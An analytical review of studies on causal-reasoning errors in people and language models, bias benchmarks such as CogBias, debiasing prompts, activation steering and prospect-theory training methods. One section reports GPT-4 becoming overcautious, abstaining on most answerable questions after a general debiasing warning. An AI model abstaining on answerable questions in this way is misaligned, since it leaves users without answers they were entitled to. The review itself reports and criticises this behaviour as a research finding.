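The questions come from an experiment on people in Rehder and Waldmann's *Failures of explaining away and screening off*. Each question concerns two causes that can each produce the same effect. In one story, high urbanization and low interest in religion each cause high socio-economic mobility. The student learns, for example, that a society has high mobility and low urbanization, and rates from 0 to 100 how likely the society is to have low interest in religion. Other stories are about the economy and the weather.

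The students' first error was weak explaining away. Suppose a friend has a headache, which either drinking or flu could have caused. Learning that she was drinking last night should make you less confident that she has flu, because the drinking already explains the headache, and learning that she wasn't should make you more confident. When the effect was present, the students did judge one cause less likely if the other was present than if it was absent, but only by about 10 points.

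Their second error was to treat independent causes as linked. If you don't know whether your friend has a headache, learning that she has been drinking shouldn't change how likely you think she is to have flu. But when the students knew nothing about the effect, they judged one cause more likely if the other was present. Psychologists call this a Markov violation because it breaks an independence rule called the Markov condition.

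The stories leave out how common each cause is, how reliably it produces the effect, and how often the effect occurs without either cause, so no single number is correct. Dettki and colleagues did this deliberately, to study what people and models assume when such figures are missing.

### How much explaining away is right?

To work out what the answers should be, we need a rule for combining the causes. Dettki and colleagues use one called the noisy-OR:

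$$P(\text{effect}) = 1-(1-m_1)^{x_1}\,(1-m_2)^{x_2}\,(1-b)$$

For each cause, $x$ is 1 when the cause is present and 0 when it is absent. The strength of a link, $m$, is the chance that a cause, when present, produces the effect. The background rate, $b$, is the chance that something unmentioned produces the effect. The effect is absent only if every cause that is present and everything in the background fail to produce it.

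Suppose each cause is 50% likely and always produces the effect ($m=1$), and there are no background causes ($b=0$). If the effect is present and the second cause is absent, the first must be present, so its probability is 1. If the second cause is also present, it fully explains the effect, so the probability of the first returns to its initial value of 0.5.

Now suppose the links have a strength of 0.6 and the background rate is 0.3. When the second cause is absent, the effect occurs 72% of the time with the first cause and 30% of the time without it. The probability of the first cause given the effect is then 0.72/(0.72 + 0.30), or about 0.71. When the second cause is present, the effect occurs 88.8% of the time with the first cause and 72% of the time without it, so the probability is 0.888/(0.888 + 0.72), or about 0.55.

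| Link strength | Background rate | First cause, if the second is absent | First cause, if the second is present | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 100% | 50% | 50 points |
| 0.9 | 0.05 | 94.8% | 52.3% | 42.5 |
| 0.6 | 0.3 | 70.6% | 55.2% | 15.4 |
| 0.5 | 0.4 | 63.6% | 54.8% | 8.8 |

The students' gap of about 10 points falls between the last two rows. Weak explaining away can therefore follow from correct reasoning about a world where causes often fail to produce their effects and effects often have other causes. Social mobility fits that description better than it fits the first row, since people in cities don't always get richer and people elsewhere sometimes do.

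This defence probably doesn't cover the whole effect. Rehder's *A Magic Act in Causal Reasoning* (2025) reports that, in similar experiments, people explained away substantially less than a causal model predicted, even though he had fitted the model's strengths and background rates to each person's answers. *Probabilistic causal reasoning under time pressure* (Kolvoort, Fisher and colleagues, 2024) tested people on problems that had correct answers. Participants first saw 32 cases, in which each cause produced the effect half the time and the effect never occurred without a cause. When the effect occurs, the probability of one cause should therefore be 100% if the other is absent and 60% if it is present. Participants still made both errors, although they had much less reason to suspect background causes.

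Part of the remaining shortfall may come from how the students gave their answers. Dettki, Lake and colleagues (2025) point out in *Do Large Language Models Reason Causally Like Us?* that the students moved a slider that started at 50, while the models gave a number. If the slider pulled every answer a third of the way toward 50, a gap of 15 points would shrink to 10.

People do not always allow for unmentioned causes. *Neglect of Alternative Causes in Predictive but Not Diagnostic Reasoning* describes experiments in which medical professionals and students overlooked other causes when they predicted an effect from a cause, but not when they reasoned from an effect back to a cause. Explaining away also involves reasoning from effect to cause.

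### Why people link independent causes

Background causes can't excuse the second error. They affect only how often the effect occurs, and here the reasoner knows nothing about the effect. If the two causes occur independently, then for any link strengths and any background rate

$$P(\text{first} \mid \text{second present}) = P(\text{first} \mid \text{second absent}) = P(\text{first})$$

In both of the worked cases, all three are 50%.

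The students might have suspected that something hidden influences both causes. Suppose a hidden factor is present half the time, and each cause has a 65% chance of occurring with it and a 35% chance without it. The probability of one cause is then 54.5% if the other is present and 45.5% if it is absent. The same suspicion would weaken explaining away, where, once the effect is known, one cause is less likely if the other is present than if it is absent. If each cause produces the effect 60% of the time, and the effect occurs 30% of the time without either, the hidden factor would reduce that difference from 15 percentage points to 7.

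The instructions may not rule this out. Dettki and colleagues describe the causes as independent, but in the sample prompt they print, they tell the model only that both causes "can independently bring about" the effect. That describes how the causes work, and causes that work independently can still tend to occur together. Cruz, Hahn and colleagues (2020), in *Explaining Away, Augmentation, and the Assumption of Independence*, give the example of two types of mosquito that rarely bite but almost always bite together. Someone with a fever who learns that one type has bitten her should become more confident that the other has too.

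There is reason to doubt that hidden causes explain the students' answers. Rehder and Waldmann told some students that high urbanization raises mobility and others that low urbanization does. If the students had been relying on what they knew about cities and religion, the two groups should have answered differently, but their answers did not differ significantly.

The other reason comes from Rehder's experiment with 112 students. They learned about a cause with two effects, each of which influenced a fourth variable. Once the students knew whether the first cause was present, they should have treated its effects as independent, but they linked them by an average of 9.6 points. Other students learned that one of the effects prevents the fourth variable instead of causing it, and they linked the effects by only 2.5 points, which could easily be chance. If the students had suspected a hidden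 influence on both effects, changing how one of them affects the fourth variable shouldn't have removed that suspicion.

Rehder had predicted this result from the mutation sampler, a theory that Davis and Rehder proposed in *A Process Model of Causal Reasoning*. According to the theory, people imagine a few concrete cases and count how often things occur together. They start from a case that obviously fits the story, with everything present or everything absent, and move on to others step by step. With enough steps, the imagined cases would match the true probabilities, but people stop early, so they imagine too many cases in which the two causes are both present or both absent. In the version with a preventive link, no case fits every part of the story, so people have no obvious place to start.

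A simple calculation shows how this could produce both errors. Suppose one imagined case in ten is left over from the starting points, with half of these having everything present and half having everything absent. The other nine in ten occur in the right proportions. If each cause is present half the time, each link has a strength of 0.6 and the background rate is 0.3, then learning that one cause is present instead of absent would raise the probability of the other from 45% to 55%. Explaining away would drop from 15 percentage points to 10, about what the students showed.

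Rehder adds that when people can imagine only a few cases, starting from likely ones generally makes their judgments more accurate overall. On this view, the errors are a side effect of a good method, much like the anchoring that Lieder and Griffiths defend. But Kolvoort and colleagues gave people deadlines of 6, 9 or 20 seconds, and neither error grew when they had less time, although people did become less accurate, mainly because their answers moved toward 50%. If people link causes because they run out of time to imagine more cases, a shorter deadline should have made them link causes more. Kolvoort and colleagues suggest that the errors may instead come from a quick habit of association that extra time doesn't correct.

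### How the models answered

Most models explained away much more than the students did, and gave one cause nearly the same probability whether or not the other was present. Dettki and colleagues measured how strictly each model follows the stated rule by fitting the noisy-OR to its answers and subtracting the background rate from the average link strength. Someone who assumes that the stated causes always produce the effect and that nothing else does scores 1, while links of 0.6 with a background rate of 0.3 give a score of 0.3. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash scored close to 1, and most models scored higher than the students.

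*Causal Strengths and Leaky Beliefs* (Dettki, 2025), an earlier workshop paper from the same project, found at least some explaining away in 27 of 30 models. The models that explained away strongly and didn't link the causes to each other had fitted background rates of at most 0.1 and fitted link strengths of 0.75 to 0.99. The second row of the table, with a gap of over 40 points, is typical of these models.

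In their 2025 comparison of four models, Dettki and colleagues found that the older models, GPT-3.5 and Gemini Pro, behaved differently. They didn't explain away at all, and they treated the causes as even more strongly linked than people did. All these models, including the strict ones, are older than the best models of late 2026.

The prompt's wording may partly explain the strict reading. In the 2025 study, the causal story begins with "Assume you live in a world that works like this", which a reader could reasonably take as an instruction to consider only the causes in the story.

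On other causal tasks, models do share human errors. In *Do Large Language Models Show Biases in Causal Learning?* (2025), models tended to infer a causal link even when the data showed that the supposed cause made no difference to the outcome. *Separable Pathways for Causal Reasoning* (2026) cites an experiment in which models could work out when either of two causes was enough to produce an effect, but failed to work out when both were needed, as adults also tend to. Dettki and colleagues' conclusion is therefore best supported for the two errors they tested.

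### Step-by-step reasoning and irrelevant text

Dettki and colleagues asked each question in eight ways. The model either answered at once or reasoned step by step first (chain of thought). The story used either real terms or random strings such as "u8jzPde0Ig". The prompt came with or without irrelevant text, which was either meaningless filler or a sentence from another story.

Chain of thought helped the weaker models most. In the workshop paper, the correlation between the students' answers and those of Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a small model, rose from 0.34 to 0.85. A model's answers can correlate this closely with the students' without containing the same errors, because the correlation measures only whether the answers fall in a similar order. Chain of thought also brought the least strict models up to the students' level of strictness or slightly above it, and made some of the strictest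 a little less strict.

Irrelevant text made many models explain away less and link the causes more often, though still less often than the students did. Chain of thought mostly reversed the drop in explaining away. Gemini 2.5 Pro answered nearly the same way in all eight conditions.

A change like this is a fault however a model reads the story, because meaningless filler can't remind a reader of other causes, as a sentence about interest rates might. Researchers can detect the fault without knowing the right number, as they can with a framing effect. But Dettki and colleagues had no human answers for prompts with irrelevant text, so they can't say whether people would be steadier. *Reasoning as Pattern Matching* (2026) found that people's judgments about everyday causes also shift with small details that seem irrelevant.

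The researchers also tested consistency by fitting the noisy-OR to ten of the answers and predicting the eleventh. In the workshop paper, the students' answers were about as predictable as a typical AI model's, so the students were probably not just guessing. However, a reasoner can be perfectly consistent and still have the wrong background rate.

### Benchmarks that leave out information

Dettki and colleagues acknowledge that their prompts don't specify whether to ignore unmentioned causes, which could explain part of the difference between people and models. This omission is useful in a study of what people and models assume, but it would be a defect if a developer scored the same questions against a fixed answer key, because someone would have to choose the missing figures. If the key were based on causal links that always hold and no background causes, a model that answered 71% instead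 of 100% would lose marks for considering a possibility the question didn't exclude.

Many ordinary benchmarks have gaps of this kind. In *Who is the richest club in the championship?*, Huang, Barlacchi and Pezzelle (2026) used a language model to find underspecified questions, which don't have a clear meaning without more context. The question in their title, for example, could refer to several championships. They classified between 16% and over 50% of the questions in several widely used datasets as underspecified, and models did significantly worse on these. When the researchers filled in the missing details and kept the accepted answers the same, scores consistently improved. Some of what had looked like poor reasoning was a mismatch between the model's interpretation and the question-writer's.

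A careful reasoner could point out that the problem doesn't say whether other causes exist, instead of silently making an assumption about them. A model asked about religion and mobility could answer that low interest in religion is certain if the two stated causes are the only ones, but only about 70% likely if other causes are common. Dettki and colleagues' format doesn't allow this answer because it requires a single number.

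Models often fail to allow for missing information even when they can. *Knowing When Not to Answer* (2026) reports that they routinely answer questions that the given information can't settle. In *Do LLMs Know What to Ask and When?* (2026), models could ask for missing facts, but they underestimated how many they needed and stopped too early. *Ask, Condition or Abstain* (2026) tests models on 274 problems with missing or conflicting premises, and gives credit for asking a question, answering conditionally or declining to answer. No model did well on all six types of problem. Models earn credit on a test like this by noticing missing information, whereas an ordinary answer key can give them credit for making the same assumption as the person who wrote the question.

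### Which style leads to better decisions?

Dettki and colleagues warn that strict rule-following may fail in uncertain situations, which are common in medicine and law. They didn't test this, since none of their questions had an outcome. *How Well Do LLMs Understand Drug Mechanisms?* (2025) found that models reasoned better about how drugs work when the prompt supplied all the relevant facts. That fits the warning, but the version without those facts also tested whether the models could recall them.

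Whether it is better to allow for unmentioned causes depends on how common they are. Suppose two diseases can cause a patient's symptoms, and the doctor has ruled out one. Treating her for the other brings no loss if she has it and a loss of 10 units if she doesn't, while a test that settles the matter brings a loss of 1 unit. If each disease always causes the symptoms and nothing else does, the doctor should treat her at once. If each disease causes the symptoms 60% of the time and unmentioned causes produce them 30% of the time, there is a 29% chance that she doesn't have the disease. Immediate treatment would then bring an average loss of 2.9 units, so the doctor should test first. If some patients fit the first case and some the second, and the doctor can't tell which, testing is better when more than about a third fit the second.

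Researchers would therefore need problems with known causes and real consequences to compare the styles. *Can LLM Agents Efficiently Identify Appliance Faults?* (McCabe, Lukens and Huang, 2026) comes close. Its models had to find the fault in a simulated espresso machine by reading sensors, running checks and guessing until they were right. Random guessing without repeats would take five attempts on average. Gemini 2.5 Pro, one of the strictest models in Dettki and colleagues' study, needed about 1.8. But the fault was always one of nine on a list, so the test favours a reasoner who assumes that the listed causes are the only ones.

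A better test would sometimes use a fault that isn't on the list. The researchers could vary how often this happened and run three versions, with instructions that say the list is complete, say it isn't, or don't mention it. They would give people and models the same cases and add up the cost of wrong repairs and unnecessary checks. They could also ask for probabilities and compute Brier scores. A good reasoner would rule out other faults when the list is complete and look for them when it isn't. If a model made the same confident diagnosis in every version, its strictness would be an error that training should correct. If people kept looking for unlisted faults after learning that there were none, their caution would also be an error.

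## Bias benchmarks and debiasing instructions: when correction lowers accuracy

The easiest way to debias a model is to add a sentence to the prompt telling it to be objective. *CogBias*, from April 2026, tried this on GPT-4o-mini, Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen2.5 72B. The instruction seemed to help a lot on survey questions, but it lowered accuracy by 4.4 percentage points on questions about probabilities and decisions. *CogBias* calls this backfiring, but it uses "accuracy" in an unusual sense, and much of the apparent drop may come from the answer keys.

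The study sorts biases into four families and uses an existing benchmark for each. For judgment, it uses Malberg and colleagues' tests of 30 biases, such as anchoring. The information-processing benchmark tests whether a model comparing two AI-written answers prefers whichever comes first, and the response benchmark tests whether it favours the first option in opinion surveys. The social family mainly covers stereotypes, which are a separate subject.

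GPT-4o-mini's choice between two answers depended on their order in 30% of cases, Llama's in 56% and Qwen's in 66%. This is a fault by any standard, because swapping two answers doesn't change their quality, but it does little harm when the answers are about equally good. Telling the models that the order was random and irrelevant made almost no difference. A developer who uses a model as a judge would do better to ask in both orders and treat a changed verdict as a tie.

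On the survey questions, the models picked the first option 77% to 79% of the time, compared with 36.8% expected by chance. An instruction improved their "position independence" by 40.5 points. If $p$ is the share of first-option choices, the formula for this measure is

$$1 - 2\,|p - 0.5|$$

A model that chose the first option at the chance rate would score 0.74, while one that chose it half the time, well above that rate, would score a perfect 1. In the paper's printed example, the version with the instruction also lists the options in a different order. A model that always answers that living standards will "get better" would pick the first option only when that answer is listed first. The reordering could therefore account for some of the 40.5 points.

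### What the accuracy figures measure

Each judgment test has a control version and a treatment version, which adds something meant to trigger the bias. CogBias counts a treatment answer as accurate if it matches the model's own answer to the control. The instruction told models to "base your decision only on the objective facts and expected outcomes". The table gives the five biases that improved most and the five that worsened most, averaged over the three models. (The paper heads the two columns of matches "biased" and "neutral", but the trigger is present in both.)

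| Bias | Change in points | Matches without the instruction | Matches with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illusion of control | +7.7 | 16.5% | 24.2% |
| In-group bias | +7.0 | 44.7% | 51.7% |
| Framing effect | +6.6 | 17.7% | 24.3% |
| Risk compensation | +5.8 | 35.6% | 41.4% |
| Fundamental attribution error | +4.5 | 55.5% | 60.1% |
| Negativity bias | −11.6 | 30.8% | 19.2% |
| Halo effect | −13.4 | 57.9% | 44.6% |
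| Mental accounting | −16.6 | 33.4% | 16.8% |
| Disposition effect | −19.6 | 82.4% | 62.8% |
| Hyperbolic discounting | −21.0 | 42.8% | 21.8% |

CogBias suggests that the instruction may "interfere with valid heuristics" in decisions about time and money. These figures can't establish that, because a heuristic is valid if it leads to good decisions, and the study measured only whether two answers agreed.

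A simpler explanation is that the instruction changed the models' answers to both versions. The paper doesn't state whether the researchers repeated the control questions with the instruction added. In the test of hyperbolic discounting, the control offers a smaller reward now or a larger one a little later, and the treatment moves both rewards into the distant future. The bias is to take the smaller reward in the control but wait for the larger one in the treatment.

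Suppose a model always takes the immediate reward in 100 control choices and takes the earlier reward in 43 of the 100 matching distant choices. Its answers match in 43 pairs, so its accuracy is 43%. With the instruction, it takes the earlier reward in only 22 distant choices, so if the researchers reuse the old control answers, its accuracy falls to 22%. But the instruction might also have persuaded it to wait in 78 of the control choices. Its new answers would then match in at least 56 pairs and perhaps all 100, so reusing the old answers would turn an improvement of at least 13 points into a measured drop of 21.

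The models may also have overcorrected. A model that rates a product too highly because the company is well regarded (the halo effect) might, once warned, rate it too low. The direction of the change would reveal overcorrection, but the paper reports only the share of matches for each bias. Or perhaps any extra sentence would have disrupted the answers. The researchers could have tested this by adding an irrelevant instruction of the same length.

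Many of the mismatches are probably small. CogBias counts a judgment answer as biased only if it moves by more than one option, such as from 50% to 70%, and 19.8% of answers across all 30 biases did. The ten biases in the table produced mismatches 58% of the time. If all of these had counted as biased, they would have contributed 19.4 percentage points to the overall rate, leaving only 0.4 points for the other 20 biases.

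The figures for the disposition effect are especially puzzling. Investors show this effect when they sell assets that have gained value and keep those that have lost it. Malberg and colleagues describe two assets, one up and one down, ask which to sell, and then swap the gain and the loss. A model that always sells the winner, or always sells the loser, changes its answer after the swap. An 82.4% match rate therefore means that the models usually chose the same asset regardless of which had gained. But Malberg and colleagues, whose 20 models included two of these three, found a strong average tendency to sell the loser, which should produce few matches.

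The drop to 62.8% doesn't show that the instruction made the models more prone to the disposition effect, because they may instead have begun selling losers more often. The recent gain or loss is one of the few facts in the question, so a model told to rely on objective facts might well give it more weight.

### Steering a model away from bias

The researchers also tried activation steering, which changes a model's internal signals while it runs. Each layer of a model passes on a long list of numbers, called activations, to the next. The researchers gave Llama and Qwen the same questions with two kinds of guidance, one encouraging a heuristic and the other warning against it, and averaged the difference in activations to get a direction, $v$. While the model answered, they subtracted a multiple of that direction from the activations $h$ at one layer:

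$$h' = h - \alpha v$$

The parameter $\alpha$ sets the strength of the correction. At the best settings, steering reduced the share of responses counted as biased (the bias score) by 26% to 32%.

But random directions worked about as well. At a strength of 1.5, the learned directions lowered the bias score by an average of 12.0 points and random ones by 11.3. The random directions did better in three of the eight combinations of model and bias family, and none of the eight differences was statistically significant. CogBias still describes the learned directions as having a small, consistent advantage. Its other interpretation, that any large enough disturbance lowers the score, fits the results better.

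Disturbing a model can lower its bias score without improving its reasoning. A model that answers "50%" to every judgment question will always match its control answer. In preliminary tests, accuracy on ten very easy questions, such as the capital of France, fell from 100% to 6.7% at a disturbance strength of 0.5.

The paper's abstract reports the 26% to 32% reduction alongside negligible loss of ability for Llama, but these results come from different settings. Llama needed steering strengths of 1.6 to 3.0 for the large reductions. The researchers tested its wider abilities on 25 benchmarks at a strength of 0.1, which reduced bias by only 5% to 9%. They tested Qwen with judgment steering at a strength of 2.2, and its scores fell by an average of 19.0 points across the benchmarks and by 50.5 points on medical exam questions. This is the study's clearest case of a correction that lowered accuracy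 in the ordinary sense.

CogBias also reports that a simple classifier could tell from the activations which guidance a model had read, with 97.8% accuracy, and takes this as evidence that models represent biases internally. In an earlier version of this test, only one of the two prompts contained an instruction. The classifiers scored over 99% even at the first layer, and the researchers rightly concluded that the classifiers were just detecting the instruction. Both new prompts contain guidance of equal length, but the wording still differs. For judgment biases, average accuracy across all 80 layers was 99.8%, so no layer, including the first, can have scored below about 85%. By the same reasoning, the new classifiers may be detecting the difference in wording.

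### When the answer key is wrong

Some of the judgment tests count a sensible answer as biased. In one, a manager estimates whether a new line of eco-friendly cleaning products will succeed. In the treatment version, the prompt also includes the information that another company recently launched a similar line and gained market share. Malberg and colleagues use this to test for the availability heuristic, so a model that becomes more optimistic gets a positive bias score. But the other launch is evidence about whether customers want such products.

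Suppose that half of all markets are favourable, and that launches succeed 70% of the time in favourable markets and 30% of the time elsewhere. Before hearing that the other launch succeeded, the manager should estimate a 50% chance of success. Afterwards, she should be 70% confident that the market is favourable and raise her estimate to 0.7 × 70% + 0.3 × 30%, or 58%. If the success rates are 90% and 10%, she should raise it to 82%. CogBias would count the increase to 82% as biased, although it follows from Bayes' rule. Thorstad's objection to the anchoring study also applies here.

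The scoring key for risk compensation has a similar fault. The test describes a risky option, and the treatment version adds that a new regulation has made it safer. A model that becomes more willing to take the option gets a positive bias score, though lower risk is a good reason to take it. Malberg and colleagues note that some researchers consider this behaviour rational. The instruction's 5.8-point "improvement" on this test may mean that the models gave less weight to the regulation.

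In the control version of the mental accounting test, an investment has been lost and the question is whether to make it again. In the treatment version, there has been an unrelated loss of the same size and the question is whether to go ahead with the original investment. The test comes from a question about theatre tickets, where losing a ticket and losing the same amount of cash should have the same effect on whether to see the play. But losing an investment may reveal a lot about the project, unlike losing a ticket, which reveals nothing about the play. Unless the loss is described as an accident, a manager could reasonably answer the two versions differently.

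CogBias's scoring even seems to reverse the test of the bandwagon effect, the tendency to follow the majority. The test asks a model to choose between two opinions labelled A and B, then repeats the question with the labels swapped. The majority favours A both times. A model that judges the opinions on their merits will answer A once and B once, while a model that follows the majority will answer A both times. Malberg and colleagues correctly treat a changed answer as a sign of independence. CogBias counts matching answers as accurate and describes no exception for this test, so it would give full marks to the model that follows the majority.

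### A discounting test, worked through

Hyperbolic discounting had the largest fall in the table, and its answer key is less obviously wrong. Someone who takes $100 now over $110 in a month, but prefers $110 in 13 months to $100 in 12, seems to treat the same one-month wait differently. However, a promised reward may never arrive. If it has a constant risk $\lambda$ of vanishing, its chance of surviving $t$ months is $e^{-\lambda t}$. When $\lambda$ is known, each month's delay lowers the reward's value by the same proportion, so the two choices conflict.

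People rarely know $\lambda$. Someone who is unsure should weight each possible rate by its probability, as *A Computational Analysis of Aberrant Delay Discounting in Psychiatric Disorders* explains. In 1998 the evolutionary theorist Peter Sozou proposed an exponential prior, described by Said (2018), in *Hyperbolic discounting*, on which low rates are more likely than high ones. If the prior has a mean of $k$, the average chance of survival is

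$$\int_0^\infty \frac{1}{k}\,e^{-\lambda/k}\,e^{-\lambda t}\,d\lambda = \frac{1}{1+kt}$$

With $k$ at 0.1 a month, the four offers have these values:

| Offer | Chance of survival | Value today |
|---|---|---|
| $100 now | 100% | $100.00 |
| $110 in 1 month | 90.9% | $100.00 |
| $100 in 12 months | 45.5% | $45.45 |
| $110 in 13 months | 43.5% | $47.83 |

The first two offers are equally good, but the fourth is better than the third. If the larger reward were $109, she would take the $100 now but still prefer to wait in the distant pair, where the $109 would be worth $47.39 and the $100 would be worth $45.45. Malberg and colleagues' test would count this as hyperbolic discounting, but she isn't impatient. *A hyperbolic decay of subjective probability of obtaining delayed rewards* points out that Sozou's account excludes any dislike of waiting and values each reward only by its expected amount.

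The distant choice matters only if both promises survive for a year, and promises that last that long were probably safe ones. She can anticipate this, so she is more willing to wait an extra month a year from now than now.

Now suppose that the year passes and both promises are still good. She should update her beliefs about the risk. Multiplying the prior by $e^{-12\lambda}$, the chance of surviving 12 months at each rate, gives another exponential distribution, with a mean of

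$$\frac{k}{1+12k} = \frac{0.1}{2.2} \approx 0.045$$

The chance that the larger reward survives one more month is now 1/1.045, or about 95.7%. That makes the $110 worth $105.22, more than the $100 she could take at once, so she still prefers to wait. She would wait even for $109, which would be worth $104.26. If she takes the $100 anyway, Sozou's argument doesn't justify her choice.

Dasgupta and Maskin, in *Uncertainty and Hyperbolic Discounting*, make the same criticism of Sozou's model, using taxes as an example. In February, most people would rather do a painful seven-hour task on 1 April than an eight-hour one on 15 April, but as April approaches they postpone it. Sozou's model predicts that they should instead become more determined to do it on 1 April, because if nothing has removed the task by the end of March, nothing is likely to remove it in the next two weeks.

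They also suggest that people may really change their minds because they are unsure when a reward will arrive. They imagine a blackbird that can watch either a raspberry bush or a blackberry bush, with a risk of 0.1 a day that crows will eat the fruit first. The raspberries are worth 10 and should be ripe on day 5, the blackberries are worth 14 and should be ripe on day 10, and either crop has a 5% chance of ripening on each earlier day. At first the blackberries are the better prospect, with an expected value of 7.0 against 6.5 for the raspberries. If nothing has ripened early, by the end of day 5 the raspberries are worth 10 and the blackberries only 9.3, so the bird should switch to the raspberries.

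This excuse doesn't apply to a reward with a fixed date, and Dasgupta and Maskin accept that urges suited to uncertain dates can mislead people when the dates are unusual. Sozou's excuse justifies taking $100 now over $110 in a month only if $k$ is at least 0.1, which means at least a 9% chance that the promise fails within the first month. That estimate might be reasonable for a stranger's promise, but hardly for a salary from a solvent employer.

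Malberg and colleagues ask each model the two questions in separate conversations, without a year passing between them. Their test therefore covers only stated choices, which Sozou's defence can justify. To test for an actual reversed choice, a researcher would have to tell the model that 12 months have passed, that both offers still stand and that it may choose again.

### Labelling answers "rational" or "human-like"

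Bini and colleagues sort answers into three groups (rational, human-like and other) so that they don't treat every irrational answer as a human bias. They judge beliefs by Bayes' rule and preferences by expected utility, under which the rational choice is the option with the highest average value on the chooser's own scale.

In one question, a person receives $1,000 and then chooses between a sure $500 and a 50% chance of another $1,000. In a second, the person receives $2,000 and then chooses between a sure loss of $500 and a 50% chance of losing $1,000. Both questions offer the same final amounts, $1,500 for certain or an even chance of $1,000 or $2,000. Most people take the sure option in the first and gamble in the second, a pattern Bini and colleagues label human-like. They label only choosing the sure option both times as rational.

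Expected utility doesn't require that. Someone who enjoys risk should gamble both times, which counts as "other". Someone who cares only about the average amount of money values every option at $1,500 and may choose any of them, including the human-like pair. A model advising a large company on small bets should take close to this view. The item therefore needs to describe the chooser's attitude to risk, or it needs to use amounts that make one option better on average and credit any consistent answer.

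This affects the paper's main finding, that larger and newer models gave more human-like answers to questions about preferences and more rational answers to questions about beliefs. Gemini 1.5 Pro, for example, gave mostly human-like answers to five of the six preference questions, Claude 3 Opus to four and GPT-4 to three. A human-like answer is better evidence of a mistake on a belief question, which can include all the numbers needed for a correct answer, than on a preference question, where the answer depends on what the chooser wants.

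Bini and colleagues also told the models to think of themselves as rational investors who use expected utility. This made answers to both kinds of question only modestly more rational. Part of the gain may have come from telling the models which standard the researchers would use to mark them. Adding further useful information to this instruction didn't reduce the biases.

Malberg and colleagues use a score from −1 to 1, where 0 means no bias. A program that chose at random averaged zero, which they present as a strength of the measure. It is also a warning to developers that useless answers can score as unbiased. The smallest Llama model, with one billion parameters, also had a surprisingly low average score, but it failed to choose an option in a third of the tests. When the signs of the scores are ignored, the average was 0.54 for the random program and 0.36 for the models, which makes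 the random program look more biased than the models. A bias score should therefore always appear alongside a measure of how good the answers are.

### Letting a model decline to answer

Debiasing instructions can work well when the questions have right answers and the instruction names the error. *Balancing Rigor and Utility* (Zhong, Wang and colleagues, 2024) tested GPT-4, Gemini 1.0 Pro and Llama 3 70B on 205 multiple-choice questions, written by a psychologist and covering eight errors such as base-rate neglect and the gambler's fallacy. Some prompts asked the model to define cognitive bias and look for it in its reasoning, while others named the bias that the question tested. Each prompt either required an answer or let the model choose "I am not sure".

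The table gives GPT-4's results as shares of all 205 questions. Where GPT-4 could abstain, the shares are calculated from the paper's accuracy and error rates, which are consistent with each other only if the error rate is a share of all the questions, including those GPT-4 abstained on.

| Guidance | Could abstain? | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | No | 33% | 67% | – |
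| None | Yes | 36% | 39% | 25% |
| Look for any cognitive bias | No | 68% | 32% | – |
| Look for any cognitive bias | Yes | 30% | 11% | 59% |
| Look for the named bias | No | 79% | 21% | – |
| Look for the named bias | Yes | 56% | 4% | 40% |

The 93.5% accuracy that Zhong and colleagues highlight for the last combination is the share of answered questions that GPT-4 got right. As a share of all questions, its right answers fell from 79% to 56% and its wrong answers fell from 21% to 4%. Abstaining is the better policy if the penalty for a wrong answer is more than about 1.3 times the credit for a right one. Under the scoring rule that Kalai and colleagues propose for calibration training, that penalty corresponds to a confidence threshold of about 57%.

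The more general warning made GPT-4 far too cautious. When it had to answer, it got 68% of the questions right. When it could abstain, it did so on more than half of them, and the share it got right fell to 30%. This is a better example of overcorrection than anything in CogBias, because the questions had an answer key that didn't depend on the model's earlier answers. "I am not sure" was never the right answer, so abstaining could avoid an error but could not earn a correct answer.

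Naming the bias also gives the model a hint that users can rarely supply. GPT-4o could partly supply this hint itself, identifying the exact bias in 65% of the questions and a broader category or synonym in another 15%. But the intuitive answer was wrong in every question. A model trained to look for base-rate neglect might find it where there is none. For example, it might tell a woman with a positive mammogram that she probably doesn't have cancer when a biopsy has already confirmed that she does. A fair test would include questions where the intuitive answer is correct.

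Zhong and colleagues argue more broadly that some biases help models decide efficiently. Their results don't show this, since looking for biases raised the accuracy of all three models on questions designed so that biases lead to wrong answers.

### What a test item has to specify

An answer that differs from the key counts as an error only if the item contains enough information to rule out other reasonable answers. For the discounting test, the item could state that a bank guarantees both payments, that the recipient wants as much money as possible, and that she can borrow at 1% a month. She should then wait for the $110 however impatient she is. If she needs money now, she can borrow $100, repay $101 in a month and keep $9. Taking the $100 would be a mistake in both the near and the distant choice, even if a model did so consistently.

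When an item adds information between two versions, its author also has to decide how much the right answer should change. For the cleaning products, the author should state how often launches succeed in good and bad markets, so that a model can work out the 58%. If the right answer should stay the same, the author should explain why the new information is irrelevant, for example because the other company's figures were invented. When such facts are missing, as in the causal stories about religion and social mobility, a model should get credit for pointing that out.

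For some tests, the author needs to specify only how the model's two responses should be related. Two descriptions of the same facts should get the same rating, and two AI-written answers should keep their ranking when they swap positions. The bandwagon test requires the model's chosen label to change when the opinions swap labels. These tests are the easiest to defend, but a broken model can easily pass them, so the same model should also have to answer questions where the facts change and its answer should change with them.

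## KTO and Humanline: training methods that build in human distortions

Whereas debiasing tries to remove human distortions from a model's answers, KTO and Humanline build them into the training procedure, and their inventors report that this produces better models. Both methods draw on prospect theory, Kahneman and Tversky's account of how people choose between gambles, which they published in 1979 and extended in 1992.

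### How people value gambles

To find a gamble's expected value, we multiply each outcome by its probability and add up the results. Prospect theory replaces both the outcomes and the probabilities with distorted versions. Its value function treats each outcome as a gain or loss from a reference point, such as the money a person has now. A gain of size $x$ and a loss of the same size have the values

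$$v(\text{gain of } x) = x^{\alpha}, \qquad v(\text{loss of } x) = -\lambda x^{\alpha}$$

The 1992 median estimates were 0.88 for $\alpha$ and 2.25 for $\lambda$, the loss-aversion coefficient. Because $\alpha$ is below 1, a second $100 adds less value than the first.

The weighting function distorts a probability $p$:

$$w(p) = \frac{p^{\gamma}}{\big(p^{\gamma} + (1-p)^{\gamma}\big)^{1/\gamma}}$$

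If $\gamma$ is 1, the weight equals the true probability. Tversky and Kahneman estimated $\gamma$ at 0.61 for gains. At that value, people treat a 1% chance as if it were 5.5% and a 90% chance as if it were 71%.

The 1992 theory applies this formula to the chance of doing at least as well as a given outcome. Suppose a gamble pays $100 with a probability of 20% and $50 with a probability of 60%. People treat the 20% chance of $100 like 26%, and the 80% chance of at least $50 like 61%. The weight on the $50 is the difference, 35%, so people underweight the middle prize and overweight the top one.

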